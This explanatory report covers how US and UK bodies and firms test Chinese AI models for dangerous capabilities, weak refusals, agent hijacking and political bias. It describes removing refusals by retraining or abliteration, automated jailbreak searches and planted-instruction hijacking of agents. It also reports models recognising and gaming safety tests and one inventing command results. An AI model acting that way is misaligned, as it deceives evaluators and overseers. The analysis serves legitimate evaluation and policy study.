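# When foreign evaluators find dangerous capabilities in another country's released AI models

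## How one country tests another country's AI model

Since January 2025, government institutes and companies in the United States and Britain have tested several AI models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Moonshot AI. Some of these tests measure commercial qualities, such as how good the model is for its price. Others check whether the model could help somebody do serious harm, for instance by writing working cyberattacks or assisting with a biological weapon. Evaluators call such an ability a dangerous capability, even if the model refuses requests to use it. A government that finds one in a rival country's model does not regulate that model and cannot give its developer orders, but it has to decide whom to tell. It could tell the model's home government, meaning the government of the country where the developer is based.

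### Open weights

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, has 320 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Developers of open-weight models instead publish the file, often on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it.

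A company that sells access to a model can close an account, add a filter overnight or switch the model off, but none of these steps affects copies that people have already downloaded. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official who favours restrictions on Chinese models concedes that a ban cannot recall weights already on somebody's server. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, compares the problem with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. Telephone equipment stays where it is installed, whereas users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products that never disclose its origin. Licences also do little to stop criminals, because they work only when people obey them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence, for example, requires a separate agreement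 from model-hosting businesses with over $20 million in annual revenue.

The same goes for safeguards, which come in two layers. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and may also add filters that block requests or answers. The filters stay on the developer's servers when someone downloads the weights, so whoever runs the model has to supply the monitoring and controls, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. The trained refusals are part of the downloaded model, but a user can remove them by further training or by "abliteration", which suppresses the internal pattern that produces refusals. The House committee puts the cost of removing them from Zhipu's newest model as of September 2026 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

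The developer's last chance to control a model is therefore at release. Z.ai seems to have recognised this with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent the two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then published the weights under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. A warning during such a delay can still change what the developer releases, while a later one can only affect the next model or help defenders prepare for this one.

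### Who does the testing

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for testing other countries' AI models. CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. It was the US AI Safety Institute until the government converted it in June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out its tasks. CAISI would lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems.

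A month later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* directed CAISI to research frontier models from the People's Republic of China and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". These evaluations cover only political bias. Weapons and hacking fall under a separate item in the plan, which the law firm Steptoe quotes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. That item calls for national-security evaluations by CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions, which may cover biosecurity and the use of foreign AI in the United States. When NIST announced its first published DeepSeek evaluation that September, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it described the China task as a direction to "conduct research and publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC".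 This description omitted the political subject and the words "as appropriate", which had left publication to CAISI's discretion.

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page for the renamed center lists nearly the same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI". The published assessments of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 carry the older name. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the center had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, had begun reporting informally to a White House office, and had stopped publishing its research.

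Britain's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, tests leading systems before and after launch, and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. Its testing can include Chinese models because, as it wrote in November 2024, it regularly evaluates publicly available models alongside those that companies share with it. According to the Just Security article, AISI did not publish a standalone assessment of a Chinese model until July 2026, when it published one of Kimi K3.

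Besides these two bodies, security firms, an intelligence service, research groups and rival AI developers also test foreign models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep ran GLM-5.2 through cybersecurity benchmarks within days of its release. The security firm CrowdStrike examined the code that DeepSeek R1 writes, and Estonia's foreign intelligence service looked at R1's account of the Baltic states. The non-profit Epoch AI and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimate how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the best closed ones; Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* draws on both. American AI developers also test their Chinese competitors. They have the skill and computing power to do so, but they also have a commercial interest in the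 results, so someone without that interest should check them.

None of these testers needs a mandate. The Just Security article finds only one major cloud provider, Microsoft, that has ever publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model (R1), although companies that host these models seem well placed to test them. Microsoft's documentation now leaves customers to evaluate the models that Microsoft does not sell directly.

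### Four different findings

Reports on Chinese models tend to combine several measurements that have little to do with one another. NIST's DeepSeek announcement, under a headline about "shortcomings and risks", lists performance, price, resistance to attack, willingness to answer malicious requests, political narratives and download numbers. It reported that DeepSeek's capabilities lagged behind, by an especially wide margin on cyber tasks, but a hurried reader could take it for a warning about a dangerous model.

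Capability tests measure what a model can do when it attempts a task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) relies partly on ExploitBench, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across the flaws, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice.

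Safeguard tests measure which requests a model refuses. For cyber, CAISI gives each model 30 openly malicious requests, then repeats them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer something it would otherwise refuse) works best on that model. CAISI also asks a parallel set of biology questions and scores whether the model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model could therefore score very badly on the biology test by giving detailed but wrong answers that would be of little use to a weapons maker.

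Evaluators also test how well a model resists attacks that harm its own user. In agent hijacking, for example, an AI agent reading its owner's email can come across instructions hidden in a stranger's message and follow them. CAISI measures this by planting such instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office and counting how often the agent carries them out. A bad score is a reason not to deploy the model on sensitive work, but the weakness doesn't give attackers any new ability to write exploits.

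Political bias concerns what a model says about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and it matters most where people use the model as a source of information. It can occasionally affect security. CrowdStrike found that prompts on politically sensitive topics made R1 more likely to write insecure code. This is still a product defect that affects people who rely on the model, which is very different from a model helping someone with a weapon.

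A model's capabilities and its safeguards are the two measures most easily confused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator asks two models for a working software exploit 100 times each. Model A is weak and refuses nothing, so it makes 100 attempts, of which 2 work. Model B is strong but refuses 90 of the requests, so it makes 10 attempts, of which 8 work. A does far worse on safeguards because it complies with 100% of the requests, compared with 10% for B. But the dangerous-capability finding is about B, because if someone downloaded both models and removed the refusals, B would produce about 80 working exploits, assuming its success rate held, and A would still produce 2.

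If B ran only on its developer's servers, those 90 refusals would offer considerable protection, since users could not remove them. With open weights, they hinder misuse only by roughly the time and money it takes to remove them. Real models are also less consistent than B. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions but none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no malicious framing.

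### Downloaded weights or the online service

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, without sending requests to Z.ai's API or any other company's. This requires no permission, and the developer sees at most another download, but the evaluator is responsible for running the model properly. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the same one Z.ai offers its users, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that its setup wasn't reducing the model's performance.

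Testing through the developer's online service is easier but far less discreet. Every prompt passes through the developer's machines, where staff can read it, block it or close the account that sent it. The company's filters also affect the answers, so the results describe the service customers use. CAISI warns that tests against the APIs might give different results from its own, especially on security and safeguards. Until the weights are released, though, an outside evaluator can test the model only this way unless the developer offers another.

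When CAISI compared American and Chinese models, it tested the capabilities of the American ones with their surrounding filters switched off. The public cannot get these versions, so CAISI presumably needed the companies' cooperation. For its safeguard tests, it switched the filters back on for the American models but ran the Chinese ones with no added filters, as a person hosting them at home would. That comparison makes sense for anyone worried about what a downloader can do, but it is weak evidence of how Z.ai's own website handles malicious requests.

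### Elicitation

A capability score also depends on how hard the evaluator tries to draw out the model's abilities. This effort, called elicitation, covers the prompts, the software tools around the model and the amount of computing it may use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also capped two of its longer tests at a million "weighted tokens" per task. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. The cap counts written tokens in full and read tokens at a steep discount.) ExploitBench runs stopped after 300 messages. AISI has reported that raising such caps changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress, and a determined attacker may well use more computing than a government tester. An attacker can also retrain the model or remove its refusals, whereas CAISI left every model's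 trained-in refusals in place.

Tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, described one scenario as probably fictional. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may mislead the evaluator about how it behaves elsewhere. Cheating raises scores, and AISI said in July 2026 that it had found some in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Still, a careful demonstration that a model can build an exploit is much harder to doubt than a report that it cannot, because most complaints about weak elicitation apply only to the negative result.

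### What an evaluator can do with a worrying result

Suppose the finding holds up. The evaluator, or the government it works for, has roughly five options, and can combine them.

- Keep it secret. This can be deliberate or just drift. The former State Department official says he saw CAISI test R1 within a week of its release, after which the results sat inside the Commerce Department for months. In Britain, AISI mentioned internal evaluations of open-weight models from 2025 when it published its first analysis of the gap with closed models in July 2026.
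- Publish it. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, a month after the model came out. Publication reaches defenders, customers and the developer at once. It also reaches attackers, who can read in CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 that it beats GLM-5.2 at building exploits.
- Tell the developer privately. Software security has a long habit of this: the finder reports a flaw and allows time for a repair. AISI has explored carrying the practice over to AI safeguards. With open weights, a repair reaches only the people who choose to download the new version.
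- Tell allies. The United States and nine other governments, Britain's among them, already share evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and a pair of close partners can go further and test a model jointly, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3.
- Notify the home government, that is, tell it directly, whether or not anything is published.

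No agency is clearly responsible for the last option. The Commerce Department's list of CAISI's duties includes coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, and representing American interests abroad against burdensome regulation. UK AISI speaks of informing "allied governments". Neither description makes anyone responsible for telling Beijing.

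## DeepSeek R1 in 2025: tests by Western companies and an unpublished US government test

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and put its weights online under the MIT licence. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3, a model released a month earlier, and released a slightly modified version of R1, called R1-0528, in May. Within about six weeks of R1's release, a security company, a rival AI developer and a non-profit had each reported on it. The earliest reports covered which requests R1 would refuse, and evidence about its capabilities came later.

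### Anthropic's biological-weapons questions

In early February, Schneider (2025) interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. When Schneider asked whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek, Amodei replied that one of Anthropic's national-security evaluations checks whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating this information. But he said he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", although they might be later that year or the next.

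This is a finding of weak safeguards, and Amodei himself said there was no present danger. His description blurs the difference between weak safeguards and dangerous capabilities, because the evaluation sounds like a test of a model's knowledge but the result he gave was about its refusals. He didn't say how many questions Anthropic had asked, how other models had scored or which DeepSeek model he meant.

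In September, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave some figures in written answers to the House committee on China. Representative Haley Stevens had put it to him that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" the requests that R1 answered. Clark (2025) reported in *Questions for the Record* that Anthropic had given R1-0528 a set of 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, and two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. R1-0528 refused far less often, but the Claude models still answered about half of the questions, so they didn't refuse consistently. The sample is also small, with each question worth about four percentage points. Clark withheld the questions, with good reason, but he also didn't publish the grading method or say whether the Claude models had Anthropic's extra filters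 switched on. His figures can't confirm Amodei's "no blocks" either, because they describe the May version of R1.

Clark was clearer than Amodei about capability, writing that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". R1-0528 was better than the original R1 at cybersecurity but generally behind Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released in February. It had improved little in biology. In most of the areas Anthropic assessed, it was about six months behind the leading American models.

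Both men were arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China when they described these results, and the refusal figures help their case. The capability finding is easier to accept, because a company trying to alarm Congress would have had little reason to volunteer that R1 added no new national-security risk.

### The Cisco jailbreak test

On 31 January, a few days before the Amodei interview, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1's resistance to jailbreaks. They randomly chose 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests covering subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities, and used an automated program to search for a jailbreak for each one. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, and checked the results with software and human review. The program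 found a working jailbreak for all 50 requests, an attack success rate of 100%. The assessment cost less than $50.

Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had bombarded R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts and that it failed all of them. This suggests a fixed list of tricks, but the program searched for whatever worked on each request. The 100% score therefore means that an automated attacker could always get R1 to comply, which is a weaker claim than that R1 answers any harmful question asked plainly.

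The comparison with other models matters more than R1's 100% failure rate. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 failed 96% of the time, according to Futurism, and a reader commenting under Cisco's post put GPT-4o at 86%. R1 did worst on this test, but two widely used American models also did poorly, and several other commenters complained that the post singled R1 out for being Chinese.

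Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" R1's safety. Its test did not isolate the effect of those methods, and Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly. An academic study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), offers better evidence because it compares R1 with V3, the model it was built on, and finds some signs that R1 is substantially less safe. It also finds that R1 can write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta. This is closer to a capability than anything in Cisco's results, since an attacker could use R1 to get past another model's safeguards.

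Cisco's test found only that the model's safeguards were weak. Cisco counted an attack as successful when the model gave an affirmative answer, whether or not that answer would have helped a criminal. It published the benchmark, sample size and settings, but said only that its attack program was similar to the method in its commercial product. One commenter asked for enough detail to repeat the test and didn't get it. Cisco's post recommends third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells.

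### DeepSeek's account of R1's safety

DeepSeek's fullest response came in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the paper the first peer-reviewed study of the model. About a week earlier, Clark had complained to Congress that DeepSeek had not disclosed what safety testing, if any, it did before release.

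In its ethics statement, which also appears in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that jailbreaks can make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It adds that users can weaken the model's built-in protections by training it further. DeepSeek rates R1's inherent safety as "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and says that its risk control system raises this to a superior standard.

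The supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains how this system works on DeepSeek's official service. After each exchange, software checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's reply to V3 with a review prompt that lists 11 safety standards, on matters such as illegal activity, privacy and compliance with local laws. The service may then retract the reply, depending on the result of V3's review. By this description, V3 does not review a harmful request that contains none of the keywords.

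These filters do not come with the downloaded weights. DeepSeek recommends that anyone offering R1 as a service build something similar, and prints the review prompt in full to help them.

This account conflicts with Cisco's result less than it seems to. If GPT-4o really scored 86% on Cisco's test, a model "comparable to GPT-4o" could easily score 100%. The disagreement is mainly about whether that level should be called moderate. DeepSeek's claim about the full service is harder to compare with the outside tests, since CrowdStrike, for example, deliberately tested the bare model so that such filters would not affect its results.

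DeepSeek's safety report covers the control system, public safety benchmarks, an in-house test set, performance in different languages and resistance to jailbreaks. All of this concerns how R1 responds to unsafe requests. The report has no section on how much R1 could help a skilled attacker or a novice seeking a biological weapon, so the developer provides no evidence on dangerous capabilities to compare with the outside evidence.

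### What R1 could do on its own

METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, ran the most thorough published test of R1's capabilities. Its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), published on 5 March, covers 76 tasks in areas including cyberattacks, software engineering, AI research and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running). The tasks take skilled people between five minutes and eight hours. Because all of them are easier than actual autonomous cybercrime or replication would be, a poor score is reasonable evidence that a model isn't dangerous, though a good score wouldn't prove that it is.

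A language model only produces text, so METR wrapped R1 in software that let it run commands. At each step, R1 made a plan, proposed six commands and scored them, and the software ran the highest-scoring one. METR repeated almost every task at least five times and compared the results with how long human experts had needed. It then fitted a curve to find the task length at which R1 would succeed half the time.

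That length was 35 minutes for R1 and just under 33 for V3, so the reasoning training added very little. R1 performed slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No model METR tested could complete tasks longer than 20 minutes with 80% reliability.

Results were similar on a separate set of six AI research problems. With 16 hours per problem, R1 performed about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile, or roughly as well as o1 did with one hour. METR found no significant evidence that R1 had autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models, although it was 5 to 28 times cheaper to run than equally capable earlier models, depending on the provider.

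This is a negative finding, so its strength depends on how hard METR tried to draw out R1's capabilities. METR says it did only "moderate elicitation", and it had noticeably improved R1's performance on practice tasks in less than a week, which suggests that a team that spent longer could have got further. R1 often invented the results of commands it had never run and was bad at recovering from its own mistakes. METR thought that further training for this kind of work could help significantly, and anyone who downloads the weights can try this. METR also did not check whether R1 was deliberately underperforming.

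It did publish its method in unusual detail, including the scoring formula and a selection of full transcripts, but it kept most of the tasks private so that future models could not train on them. Readers can at least see where the result might be too low, which they cannot do with Amodei's remarks or Clark's figures.

### A rival's model as a reason to release

By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was using Chinese models for a different purpose. It was preparing gpt-oss, its own open-weight model, and wanted to know how much harm a malicious user could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model as an attacker might. They first trained it to refuse almost nothing, then to be as good as possible at biology, with the help of a web browser, and at hacking competitions. They assumed an attacker with technical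 expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

OpenAI asked whether the modified model reached the risk level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not. OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. To answer that, it needed a baseline of existing open models, and the three it tested were all Chinese: R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

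The maliciously trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, but often not by much. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly beat R1-0528 at spotting errors in laboratory protocols. On long written answers about biological threats, it was within the margin of error of all three. It was clearly better only at troubleshooting experiments. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it beat R1-0528 with web browsing by about three to five points. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

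The reasoning behind this is known as marginal risk. If an attacker can already download R1-0528, a new model of the same ability makes that attacker little more dangerous, and because nobody can recall R1-0528, the baseline risk never falls. A rival's model can therefore become a reason for a company to release its own. This also gives the evaluator an unusual incentive, because OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was stronger if R1 looked capable, whereas Anthropic's policy case was stronger if R1 looked unsafe.

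The design of the study offsets some of that temptation. OpenAI gave its own model the malicious training and left the Chinese ones as they were, so the study probably understated what the Chinese models could do. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss adds little, but it also makes the scores for R1-0528 a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models only in biology. In cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss only with its own o3, which scored higher, and without hints every model failed all of the more realistic network exercises.

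The larger weakness is that developers can use the argument repeatedly. If each new open model is allowed to score three points higher than the best one already available, no single release looks significant, but after ten releases the best available model is 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, so that small steps do not add up to a high level of danger. Publishing a dangerous-capability finding about a Chinese model could therefore have an awkward side effect, because the next American developer could cite it as proof that the capability was already available.

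### Insecure code after political prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) looked at harm to R1's own users. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, that had no bearing on the task. It gave R1 each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the security of the code, and a person who checked 85 of the answers found that the grader was right about 91% of the time.

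When the prompt included no description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open-weight model. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight more flawed answers in every hundred. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. It often planned a complete answer in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights directly, without an outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the model itself.

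The Tibet figure looks less reliable than the general pattern. Each of the 121 descriptions received only 250 answers, and picking out a striking result from so many descriptions tends to exaggerate the effect. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but doesn't say whether it corrected for multiple comparisons. The grader's mistakes are a smaller concern, provided it made them equally often for every description.

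CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line taught it to associate certain names with something negative, and that this affected the code it wrote, but says it has too little information to know. Whatever the cause, CrowdStrike found a product defect. It published the list of descriptions and the design of the experiment, but not the names of the comparison models.

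### Who heard about the results

None of the published accounts from Anthropic, Cisco, METR or CrowdStrike mentions warning DeepSeek or the Chinese government beforehand, though someone may have done so privately. METR states that it has no affiliation with DeepSeek. In its list of *Evaluation reports*, it labels the R1 test "No company involvement" and its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models "Partnership".

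Amodei addressed DeepSeek through a podcast. He advised the company to take AI safety seriously, said he would be happy for it to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and hoped its engineers would work in the United States. Some Chinese commentators reacted badly. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* translates a post from one WeChat account that agreed AI safety was important but warned against using it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another accused Amodei of double standards. He had also called for a ban on selling China another type of chip in the same interview, which probably made the reaction worse.

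Clark presented Anthropic's figures to Congress, where Stevens asked how the government could keep its evaluations confidential and stop developers from gaming them. Clark recommended more classified computing, so that testers could work without exposing their methods. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, which is a reason to be careful about sharing test details with anyone, including DeepSeek, but a much weaker reason to withhold the conclusion.

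The test results also gave little reason for an urgent warning to Beijing. No tester had found that R1 gave people a seriously dangerous ability they could not already get elsewhere. The weak refusals and faulty code were matters for DeepSeek, which could have used the details to improve its next model.

The US government may have known more. In an August 2026 article in Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed at the Commerce Department for months, which the official blames on indecisive leadership there. The official led the State Department's AI diplomacy at the time and has since written a report on Chinese AI models for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

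This is one person's recollection, and the article cites no document or second witness to support it. It also helps the author's argument that CAISI should have more money and publish faster. But the author says they saw the testing happen, and the timing fits the public record, since CAISI published no assessment of DeepSeek until September 2025. The record doesn't confirm the account, because it would look the same if CAISI had tested nothing in January.

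The article doesn't specify what CAISI tested or found, so the results could have been a dangerous capability, weak refusals or nothing significant. According to the article, officials failed to decide whether to publish them, and in the meantime the public had only Amodei's remarks and Cisco's 100% figure to rely on. The article also mentions no discussion of raising the results with China, though whoever ran AI diplomacy would have been an obvious person to do so. Such talks may have seemed unlikely to succeed. Amodei, who stressed that he had not been involved, told ChinaTalk that the US government had already sent a delegation to talk to China about AI safety and that, as he understood it, the Chinese side had shown little interest.

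## The first published US government assessment: DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI published its first assessment of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The 69-page report covers DeepSeek's original R1, the May update R1-0528, and V3.1, released in August. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously published a comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models.

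Only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, has published weights. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally rather than through the company's API. The results therefore apply to the models anyone can download, without the keyword filter and second review that DeepSeek adds on its own service.

### Performance and hacking skill

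CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measure performance. Some are public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the benchmarks. The figures come from NIST's December *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which reprints many of the DeepSeek results beside those of a newer Chinese model.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
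|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws in web applications) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (40 hacking-competition puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
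| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

NIST announced that the best American model solved "over 20% more" software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. This figure is relative, and it understates the gap in cyber. Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 84% more on Cybench.

The American lead also depends on picking the best American model for each test. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on GPQA and OTIS-AIME, and beat gpt-oss on three of the five tests in the table.

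### What "12 times more likely" means

CAISI measured agent hijacking with AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). In an earlier post, CAISI described AgentDojo's four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In the DeepSeek tests, agents that obeyed planted instructions sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials, all inside the simulation.

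R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, obeyed these instructions 12 times as often on average as the American frontier models, GPT-5 and Opus 4. The ratio doesn't show how often an agent will fail, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% would both produce it, but some of the separate results do. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model produced none. These failure rates make it unsafe to give such an agent access to a real inbox.

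CAISI left gpt-oss out of the ratio. It found that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, a much weaker claim than a twelvefold advantage. Some of the gap may therefore be between the leading closed models and all other models, rather than between American and Chinese models.

### What "94% against 8%" means

CAISI applied a well-known jailbreaking technique to openly malicious requests on subjects including harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This is more worrying in one respect than Cisco's 100% result against the original R1, because a user can copy a common technique without a special program.

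Unlike in the hijacking test, gpt-oss clearly did better than DeepSeek in the jailbreaking test, so publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself make the model easy to jailbreak. But gpt-oss keeps this advantage only if users don't retrain it, a limit that doesn't apply to GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights aren't public.

The 94% figure is useful to a company that wants to offer an unmodified DeepSeek model to the public. It is also relevant to misuse by people who lack the skill or patience to retrain a model. It is a poor guide to what a well-organised attacker could do after removing the model's refusals.

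### Cost, downloads and political narratives

NIST also reported that GPT-5-mini, an American model, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because it performed about as well as V3.1, and iHLS notes that the two models did not have to be similar in size. CAISI compared the total cost of completing the tasks rather than the price per token. DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but according to Ticong, its models lost that advantage once CAISI counted retries and calls to outside tools.

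News reports misstated this result. Tom's Hardware wrote that American models in general cost about 35% less, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* said DeepSeek cost 35% more. If GPT-5-mini costs 35% less, a job that costs a dollar with V3.1 costs 65 cents with GPT-5-mini, which makes V3.1 about 54% more expensive. In CAISI's 2026 tests, however, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

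To measure adoption, CAISI counted downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites, which had risen nearly 1,000% since January. It also found that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison. NIST nevertheless listed adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged. Neither measure is a count of users, because a single download can serve a whole company or go unused.

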